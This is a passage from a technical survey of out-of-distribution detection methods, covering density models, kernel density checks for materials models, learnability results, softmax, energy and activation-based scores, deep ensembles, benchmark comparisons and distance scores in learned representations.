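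For the version of Glow with a constant volume term, they derived an approximate formula for the gap:

mean log p(SVHN) − mean log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. The values a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian that Glow maps images to. Since every term is a square with a positive coefficient, the gap can't be negative whatever weights the model learns. The approximation is crude and doesn't cover the standard version of Glow, but it implies that images should become likelier as their contrast falls. In a test of this prediction, moving pixel values closer to mid-grey raised the density for both data sets.

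### Low-level statistics, complexity and coordinates

Another explanation is that these models mostly learn low-level pixel statistics, such as how closely neighbouring pixels match, which are similar across many kinds of image. Smooth, simple pictures are then easy to predict whatever they show. Glow's results support this, because a model trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for the SVHN house numbers, only 0.332 fewer than the model trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the house numbers' high density therefore comes from their simplicity rather than from training on them.

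Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose waiting times of x minutes have density e⁻ˣ. The density is 0.61 at half a minute and 0.22 at a minute and a half, so the longer wait looks more unusual. If an analyst records the logarithm of the time instead, the density at each point is multiplied by x, which gives 0.30 for the shorter wait and 0.33 for the longer one. The shorter wait now looks more unusual, although the data are the same.

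Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this dependence to explain when density should work. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible score for separating two distributions is their likelihood ratio:

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

If OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space, p_out is constant and r(x) depends only on p_in. Flagging low densities then gives the highest possible AUROC. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another, so choosing the coordinates means assuming where OOD inputs will fall. Images spread uniformly over pixel space are random noise, which pixel density detects very well (random images scored 15.773 bits per dimension). House numbers do not fit the uniform assumption because they are concentrated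 in a small, smooth part of that space.

### Likelihood ratios, complexity correction and typicality

Likelihood ratios replace the uniform assumption with a second density model. Of the two Glow models above, the one trained on SVHN fits the house numbers better by 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image, so the ratio correctly assigns them to SVHN. Developers who lack a model of the unfamiliar inputs can instead use a background model trained on broad or deliberately corrupted data. The ratio is then meant to cancel general image statistics and leave what is specific to the training set. How well this works depends on how well the background model matches the inputs that later arrive.

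*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reduced the CIFAR-10/SVHN problem by training on examples of outliers, but this approach has a similar limitation because it relies on a suitable set of outliers.

Complexity correction subtracts an estimate of the image's complexity from the number of bits the model needs to encode it. In an invented example, a model needs 2.4 bits per dimension for a house number and 3.5 for a photograph, while a general-purpose image compressor needs 2.1 and 4.5. The model needs 0.3 bits more than the compressor for the house number and 1.0 fewer for the photograph, so the corrected scores rank the house number as more suspicious. Goodier and Campbell (2023) combined this idea with a likelihood ratio computed by a diffusion model. The correction can't separate equally complex data sets, such as photographs of familiar and unfamiliar animals, unless the density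 model has learned what distinguishes them.

Typicality tests flag an input if its density is unusually high or unusually low. In the Gaussian example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so the centre, 500 nats above the average, is clearly atypical. But a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has a typical density and passes the test, although no sample would contain such an extreme coordinate. Density alone can't show whether an input resembles the data in other ways.

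### Diffusion models and learned representations

Järve and Kull's group at the University of Tartu tested whether density works better on an image classifier's representation of an image than on its pixels. They used a diffusion model to estimate density in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a standard network.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers add varying amounts of Gaussian noise to each example, and the network learns to predict that noise. With suitable scaling, this prediction estimates the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction where density rises fastest. To compute an input's log density, one can follow these gradients from the input to the pure-noise end of the process and track how the space expands or contracts along the way.

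Järve and colleagues compared this density with simpler estimators and with six established detection methods that use the same network. "Near" test sets resemble the training data, and "far" sets differ from it more. The table gives AUROC, and the bottom row shows the highest score among the six methods for each column.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
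|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Density at the noise end only | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Best established method | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion density came close to the best methods, and its AUROC for SVHN was 0.93. The two data sets, which density models in pixel space had failed to separate, were therefore mostly separable in the classifier's representation. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD result was barely better than chance. Even a single Gaussian did better, which suggests that the diffusion model had not learned the density properly. Järve and colleagues suspect that it was too small for 200 classes. Until someone tests a larger model, their results support density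 in representation space only for simpler data sets.

The diffusion loss performed better. It measures how accurately the diffusion model predicts noise at the highest noise level, conditioned on each of the classifier's five most probable classes, so it uses the classifier's predictions as well as the shape of the data. It never beat the best established method. Training the diffusion model for ImageNet-200 took about 19 hours on one graphics processor, whereas fitting the single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

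Other recent methods use a diffusion model but do not score images by likelihood. DiffPath (2024) measures how quickly an image's path towards noise changes and how much it curves. *Geometry over Density* (2026) uses the field of gradients, on the grounds that these gradients guide familiar images accurately but are unreliable for images unlike the training data. Its method is also meant to need only a few examples of a new domain, whereas earlier detectors needed 50,000 to 200,000 images and retraining for each one. By 2026, few researchers defended raw pixel likelihood as an OOD score, although the models that estimate it remain useful for computing other scores.

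### Kernel density estimation for materials

Density estimation works much better for models with a few well-chosen input features. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that predict material properties, such as the strength of steel or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting.

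They used kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small bump, or kernel, on every training point and adds the bumps up. They first rescaled each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then used the Epanechnikov kernel, which falls to zero at a fixed distance h, the bandwidth. Up to a constant factor, the density at x is:

KDE(x) ∝ Σ max(0, 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖² / h²)

They converted this into a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1:

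d = 1 − KDE(x) / (highest KDE value among the training points)

For example, with one feature, a bandwidth of 1 and training values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, the sum is highest at 0.5, where it equals 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.5. An input at 2.5 is close enough only to the training point at 3, so its sum is 0.75 and d = 1 − 0.75/2.5 = 0.7. An input at 2 is outside the reach of every kernel, so d = 1, but a range check or a convex hull would accept it because it lies between 0 and 3.

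Schultz and colleagues set the threshold from measured errors, in four steps:

1. They repeatedly split the data into training and held-out parts. In some splits they held out random points, and in others whole clusters, so that many held-out points were unlike the training data.
2. For each split, they trained the property model, fitted the KDE to the same training points, and recorded d and the prediction error for every held-out point.
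3. They labelled a prediction in-domain if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average of the training values.
4. They chose the value of d that best reproduced these labels, by maximising the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted predictions that are in-domain) and recall (the share of in-domain predictions that the check accepts).

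After that, the runtime check needs only the new input's features and the stored threshold. Schultz and colleagues tested it with four types of model on four materials data sets and one synthetic set. The table shows the results for random forests, counting each prediction separately.

| Data set | In-domain before the check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of impurities in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
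| Embrittlement of reactor steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Steel strength | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Synthetic function | 73% | 93% | 86% |

The check was very effective for metal diffusion and the synthetic function. For the other three data sets, precision equals the share of in-domain predictions before the check and recall is 100%, so the chosen threshold accepted practically everything. F1 can still be high in this case, since accepting all predictions when 64% are in-domain gives 0.78. Schultz and colleagues note that users can set a stricter threshold when precision is too low, though this lowers recall. The score was somewhat informative in all 20 combinations of model and data set, because its average precision across thresholds exceeded the in-domain share by 0.08 to 0.48.

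The link between density and error is clearer for groups of predictions than for single ones. Schultz and colleagues sorted held-out points into about ten groups by d and compared the model's root-mean-square error in each group with the error from always guessing the average. In 16 of the 20 combinations, one threshold perfectly separated the groups where the model beat the guess from those where it didn't. For random forests predicting steel strength, that threshold was 0.85. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that maximising F1 over so few groups can overfit, so these perfect scores overstate how well the threshold would work on new data.

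Low density also went with unreliable uncertainty estimates, so an error bar may be too narrow far from the training data, where a user most needs it to be wide. Each model was an ensemble, and the calibrated spread of its members' predictions gave an error bar σ. If the error bars are right, the errors divided by σ follow a standard normal distribution. Schultz and colleagues measured the area between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, and for random forests it was generally larger in groups with high d. A threshold on d separated good from bad error bars perfectly for random forests on all five data sets, but for only four of the other 15 combinations of model and data set.

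Schultz and colleagues used 5 to 25 features for each property model, mostly chosen for their relevance to the property. When they tried larger sets of up to 1,000 features for metal diffusion, F1 was about 0.09 lower than with 25 or 50. The ResNet-18 representation has 512 features, which may help explain why KDE performed near chance on it. The tests also had different aims, since Järve and colleagues tried to detect images from another data set, while Schultz and colleagues tried to detect poor predictions.

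*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) builds the method into online models for 33 materials properties. Each new prediction comes with two flags that indicate whether the error and the error bar are each likely to be acceptable.

### When OOD detection is learnable at all

Every method so far assumes something about where unfamiliar inputs lie, and Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their setting, a learning algorithm gets samples only from the in-distribution and must produce a rule that separates it from an unseen OOD distribution. The problem is learnable if, given enough samples, the rule's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible for every pair of distributions under consideration.

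If the two distributions can overlap, no rule can avoid all errors, because the same input may come from either. Fang and colleagues also showed that separating the distributions does not guarantee learnability when the learner chooses from a family of rules of limited complexity (finite VC dimension). *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their work, proves a condition under which separate distributions are learnable. When the set of possible inputs is finite, the family must contain every possible rule, except perhaps the one that labels everything OOD.

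*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed the limit on complexity and disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. For inputs described by continuous numbers, separation alone doesn't make the problem learnable, even with every rule available. Any finite sample leaves gaps where OOD inputs could lie, arbitrarily close to the training points.

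They then asked which further assumptions would help. They distinguished uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size needed depends on the pair and has no upper limit across pairs.

| Assumption about the two distributions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
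| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution has bounded size |
| They don't overlap, and one has a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution has bounded size |
| They don't overlap, and the in-distribution fills a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the in-distribution has a density | Yes | No |

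"Smoothly" here means Hölder continuity, which limits how sharply the density can change over a given distance.

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a learner that accepts an input only if it is not OOD under any pair of distributions consistent with the samples. If the distributions are more than τ apart, the learner accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest, which is a nearest-neighbour check with threshold τ. The KDE check follows the same rule when its threshold is exactly 1, with the bandwidth h in place of τ, because d reaches 1 only where no training point is within h.

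The proof guarantees that such a check works if τ is known, but we can't tell from training data alone how close unfamiliar inputs will come. Schultz and colleagues addressed this by holding out whole clusters and measuring the errors there, so the threshold depends on the kinds of novelty those clusters represent.

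## Image classifiers on ImageNet: scores taken from the model's outputs

Density and distance checks need a second model or a stored copy of the training data. Many checks for image classifiers avoid this by computing a score from numbers that the classifier produces anyway. These scores take little computation, and developers can add most of them to a classifier without retraining it. Researchers compare them mainly on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

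### Logits, softmax and the first baseline

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of (2, 1, 0) into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the top probability to 0.87. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, moderate differences between them can produce a probability close to 1.

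*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest check, which flags an input if its highest softmax probability is low. The chemical-plant example from MathWorks used this score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper also introduced the term "out-of-distribution detection".

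The table shows some of their results. SUN contains photographs of scenes, and notMNIST contains letters in different typefaces. The last row is for a network that labels the parts of speech in newspaper text.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean highest probability on these | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 56% | 0.91 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
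| MNIST | notMNIST | 92% | 0.85 |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The MNIST network classified random noise as a digit with an average probability of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because most real digits received even higher probabilities. The score therefore ranks inputs usefully, but a developer who read it as the probability of a correct answer and set the threshold at 90% could accept a large share of the noise.

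### Why confidence can rise far from the data

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) shows that high confidence on strange inputs follows from the structure of a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, z) for an input z.

Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each one. Suppose we multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every logit has the form:

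fᵢ(αx) = α·sᵢ + cᵢ

Here sᵢ and cᵢ are constants for that region and direction. If one class has the largest slope, its lead over the others grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the top probability is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction under mild conditions on the weights.

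The result applies more directly to inputs without fixed bounds, such as some sensor readings, than to photographs, which can't be scaled indefinitely because pixel values have an upper limit. For images, it mainly shows that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. To remedy this, Hein and colleagues also trained the network to give low confidence on noise images.

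### Energy, ODIN and ReAct

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers proposed several scores that improved on the softmax baseline. Newer scores outperform them on many benchmarks, but most current methods still build on them.

The energy score (2020) uses information that softmax removes. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so softmax can't distinguish an input that produces strong evidence for a class from one that produces weak evidence for it and even less for the others. The energy is:

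E = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ/T)

T is a temperature, usually 1, and a higher energy is more suspicious. The table compares two inputs:

| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | −3.0 |

The second set of logits is the first with 7 subtracted from each, so both sets give the same probabilities. A check with an energy threshold of −5 would accept the first input and flag the second.

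The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly determine the overall level of the logits. The energy score relies on familiar images activating the network more strongly, which they usually do, but training doesn't guarantee it. The score also only partly solves the ReLU problem, because if the largest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit as α grows and the input looks more and more familiar.

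ODIN (2018) keeps the highest softmax probability but changes two things. First, it divides the logits by a large temperature, such as 1,000. The score then depends almost linearly on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, so it no longer bunches up near 1. Second, it changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

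This step is meant to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It requires a backward pass to find the gradient and a second forward pass to compute the new score. Temperature scaling alone could not separate the two inputs in the table above, because subtracting 7 from every logit does not change the softmax score at any temperature.

ReAct (2021) limits the activations in the layer before the logits, because unfamiliar images sometimes activate a few units abnormally strongly. Developers choose a cap, such as the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, and lower any larger activation to the cap before computing the logits and the energy. If a logit were the sum of the activations, a familiar image with ten units at 1 and an unfamiliar image with one unit at 7 and three at 1 would both produce a logit of 10. With a cap of 1.5, the familiar image's logit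 would stay at 10, but the unfamiliar image's would drop to 4.5.

### Deep ensembles: ambiguity and disagreement

All these scores come from a single trained network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*) instead trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. The copies' predictions tend to differ more when the training data don't determine the answer.

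A classifier can face two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. The other kind comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however much data developers collect. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it could show either a husky or a wolf.

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For probabilities p₁ to p_K it is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (an even split). The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

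entropy of the average = average of the individual entropies + disagreement

The average of the individual entropies estimates ambiguity, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models know only huskies and wolves:

| Input | P(husky), model A | P(husky), model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
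| A fox | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Another fox | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The averaged prediction is 50–50 for both the blurred photograph and the first fox, so the highest average probability can't distinguish them. Disagreement between the models separates the two cases, because each model assigns a high probability to one class for the fox, but the models choose different classes. Both results are reasons to withhold the answer, but only the disagreement on the fox suggests that more training data would help.

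The method can miss inputs like the second fox. Both models classify it as a husky, so the ensemble has low entropy and no disagreement. This can happen because the models share an architecture and a training set, and may have learned the same misleading cue.

### Monte Carlo dropout

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) used dropout to get varying predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input many times and treat the different predictions as an ensemble.

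Under dropout, predictions vary more from run to run when they rest on evidence from fewer units. For example, with a dropout rate of one half and the remaining activations doubled to keep the average the same, a logit of 8 has a standard deviation of 2.8 if eight units contribute 1 each. If one unit contributes all 8, the logit is either 0 or 16, and the standard deviation is 8. The variation also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses, so it isn't a direct measure of how much relevant training data the network had.

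### Cost and performance under increasing shift

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one. ResNet-50, the usual network for ImageNet comparisons, has about 25 million weights and takes up roughly 100 MB, so five copies need about 500 MB. They can run in parallel if the hardware allows it. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, but 30 runs require about 30 times the computation. If dropout affects only the last layers, the system can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones. The standard ResNet-50 has no dropout layers, so developers would have to add them and retrain.

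Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods under covariate shift, using images with increasingly severe corruption such as blur and noise. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both declined with every method as the corruption increased. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, and about five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Adjusting a single network's temperature on familiar data made its probabilities reliable on similar images, but not on strongly corrupted ones.

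### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

For years, each new detector came with its own choice of test data, which made results hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested nearly 40 methods with the same data and code. Their benchmark for ImageNet-1K uses 45,000 familiar test images and two groups of unfamiliar ones:

- Near OOD consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its developers selected by hand.
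- Far OOD consists of iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, and OpenImage-O, a selection from a general photograph collection.

With 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to tell from the labels alone which images are "near". Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the data sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, which partly explains why near-OOD results on ImageNet are lower.

The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. ASH removes most activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest. For comparison, the table includes the nearest-neighbour score, which measures distance in the network's representation.

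| Score | Published | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 2017 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 2018 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 2020 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ReAct | 2021 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2022 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 2023 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

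Of these six methods, ASH did best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10, where the nearest-neighbour score did best. On ImageNet, six years of work raised the far-OOD result from 0.85 to 0.96 but the near-OOD result only from 0.76 to 0.78. Near OOD is the more realistic problem for many systems, since a camera is more likely to capture a new kind of animal or vehicle than a close-up of fabric.

Training the network with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each training image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 0.78 to 0.82, the highest in the benchmark. The softmax baseline rose only from 0.76 to 0.77.

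Two features of the benchmark may make the results better than they would be in operation. First, methods with adjustable settings were tuned on a sample of unfamiliar images, which for ImageNet came from the same collection as OpenImage-O. Developers rarely have a sample of the unfamiliar images their model will meet. Second, the main comparison counts only new classes as OOD and contains no corrupted or stylised images of familiar classes. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the familiar set, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and that of the softmax baseline fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

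Zhang and colleagues interpret this drop as a failure, because a blurred dog is still a dog. But the classifier was correct on only 54% of the enlarged familiar set, compared with 76% of the original. Many of the flags that lowered the AUROC must therefore have been on images it misclassified, and those flags are useful in a system meant to prevent wrong answers.

The softmax baseline and ReAct added almost nothing to the classifier's running time, but some methods, including ASH and nearest neighbours in this implementation, increased it by orders of magnitude. The main comparison did not include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so it can't show whether their extra computation would have been worthwhile.

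### How training recipes change the ranking

OpenOOD tested most scores on networks trained in a standard way, but many developers now use more elaborate recipes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the effect of the training recipe by running 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using eight OOD test sets.

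Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only up to the accuracy of the original recipe, 76.2%. Many researchers had assumed that this held in general. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among models below that level and −0.08 among models at or above it. The average decline in AUROC was small, but it varied greatly between detectors. On the more accurate models, AUROC fell a lot for ReAct and SCALE, a successor to ASH that rescales activations without removing any, but barely fell for some other scores.

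The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. A detector's average performance is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a particular network.

Krumpl and colleagues trace the problem to training recipes that discourage extreme outputs, such as MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Such recipes made the highest logits of different images more alike, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Label smoothing, another common technique, shows how this can happen. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with, say, 0.9, and spreads the remainder over all 1,000 classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001 / 0.0001),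 or about 9.1. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as this gap widens, so clear examples can end up with larger gaps than other images.

ReAct and SCALE depend on the activation patterns that the original recipe produces, and Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers tuned them to that recipe. SCALE still had the best average rank across all 56 models, but its results varied widely. GRAM (2020) came second and was more consistent. It checks whether the correlations between a network's internal features stay within the ranges seen in training. In OpenOOD, GRAM had been among the weakest methods on ImageNet, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.62. Krumpl and colleagues used a version that follows the original code and includes intermediate layers, so the weak OpenOOD result may be partly due to implementation, though the test sets also differed.

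They also measured what the scores respond to. The table gives the AUROC for separating three pairs of groups:

| Score | Correct vs misclassified familiar images | Correct familiar images vs OOD | Misclassified familiar images vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The softmax baseline gives low scores to many familiar images that the network misclassifies, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark counts these as false alarms. GRAM separates unfamiliar images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified familiar images, but it is no better than chance at finding errors among the familiar ones. A developer who chose GRAM on OOD results alone would lose most of the softmax baseline's protection against errors on familiar images.

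Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion on smaller data sets. Simple probability scores detected misclassified images best for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For unfamiliar images, the best type of score depended on the network and on how different the images were from the training images.

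Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict, without using any OOD data, which detectors would suit a network. Late in training, the representations of each class often cluster tightly around their average, an effect known as neural collapse. They measured this collapse in eight ways and trained a simple model to turn the measurements into a shortlist of detectors. They fitted the model on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18, a different architecture. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55–80%.

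This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on it, whereas a developer would still have to choose one. Longer shortlists are also more likely to contain a good detector. The networks and data sets were also much smaller than those in the ImageNet benchmark.

Developers can also train a classifier to make its outputs better for detection. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for a set of training outliers. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an even spread discards useful information. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus should look more like a truck than a cat. Their method instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, which lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-200 by about 2 points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues had found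 that training on outliers helps mainly when the later OOD images resemble them, so the choice of outliers may matter more than their targets.

### New activation-based scores

Researchers have also recently looked for information that the network discards before it computes the logits. In a typical image network, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each feature, and the network averages each grid into a single number. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) observe in *DAVIS* that this average hides how the activations are distributed. For example, a 7 × 7 grid of ones and a 7 × 7 grid with a single 49 and zeros elsewhere both have an average of 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 6.9, and their maxima are 1 and 49.

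DAVIS replaces the average with either the maximum or the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Developers can then apply an existing score, such as energy or nearest-neighbour distance, to the new values without retraining the model.

Hassan and colleagues tested it alongside earlier scores on several architectures. The table shows averages over five far-OOD data sets for two ImageNet classifiers, the vision transformer Swin-B and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B.

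| Score | Swin-B, AUROC | Swin-B, FPR95 | ConvNeXt-B, AUROC | ConvNeXt-B, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.82 | 61% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Energy | 0.62 | 78% | 0.87 | 50% |
| ReAct | 0.85 | 59% | 0.88 | 52% |
| ASH | 0.17 | 99% | 0.86 | 54% |
| SCALE | 0.29 | 98% | 0.88 | 49% |

Energy was much better than the softmax baseline on ConvNeXt-B and much worse on Swin-B. ASH and SCALE did worse than chance on Swin-B. ASH's AUROC of 0.17 means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it scored the unfamiliar one as more familiar about 83% of the time. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.83, but a developer without OOD examples wouldn't know to do this.

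DAVIS combined with nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 37% on Swin-B, compared with 50% for the best earlier method. On ResNet-50, DAVIS combined with SCALE lowered FPR95 by about 8% relative to SCALE alone. For near OOD on ResNet-50, the relative improvement was only 2.6%.

These results are for the best of several combinations on each network, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The choice of combination also matters a great deal, since the version of DAVIS that uses the maximum had an FPR95 of 67% on Swin-B with the same nearest-neighbour score. Nearest-neighbour distance worked best on the two newer networks, and energy-based scores such as SCALE worked best on the older convolutional ones. Developers who adopt DAVIS therefore still have to test which score suits their network and repeat the test whenever they change its architecture or training recipe.

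## Medical image classifiers: distance in the model's internal representation

Several scores, including the nearest-neighbour score in the ImageNet comparisons, measure how far an input lies from the training data in a network's internal representation. Medical images are a hard test for these scores because the unfamiliar part is often small. A photograph of a skin lesion may include a doctor's ink markings, or a chest X-ray may include a pacemaker, while the rest of the image resembles the training images.

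### Why not compare pixels

Distances between images computed from raw pixels depend on details that have little to do with what the images show. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The shifted picture shows the same pattern but is as far from the original as any picture can be. An ink mark that covers 1% of a photograph leaves the rest of its pixels unchanged, so the marked and unmarked versions are close together.

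A classifier's later layers respond less to position and lighting, and training makes their output vectors similar for images of the same class. These vectors also have far fewer values than the images. For example, ResNet-18 reduces a 224 × 224-pixel colour image from 150,528 values to 512.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) also prefer the internal representation to the classifier's output. A distance score can flag an image unlike any in the training set, even when softmax assigns one class a probability close to 1, because the image's representation is far from those of the training images in every class.

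### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues summarise the training data with a mean representation μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how representations spread around their own class means. For an input with representation z, the score is:

score = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This resembles leverage in chemistry but has one centre per class, so an input in the empty space between two classes can get a high score.

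Suppose there is one class, with its centre at the origin, and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviations are 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre, but their scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. If a second class had its centre at (0, 3), the point (0, 2) would score only 1²/0.25 = 4, because the score uses the closest class.

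The formula suits classes whose representations follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. The correct class probabilities then have exactly the softmax form, so Lee and colleagues reasoned that a softmax classifier's representations might be Gaussian. But other distributions also lead to the softmax form, so this is only a plausible assumption.

### Nearest neighbours in the representation

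Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on their own network and found that the representations of each class failed a standard test of normality. Their score makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. They divide each representation by its length, then measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example:

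z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖  score = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

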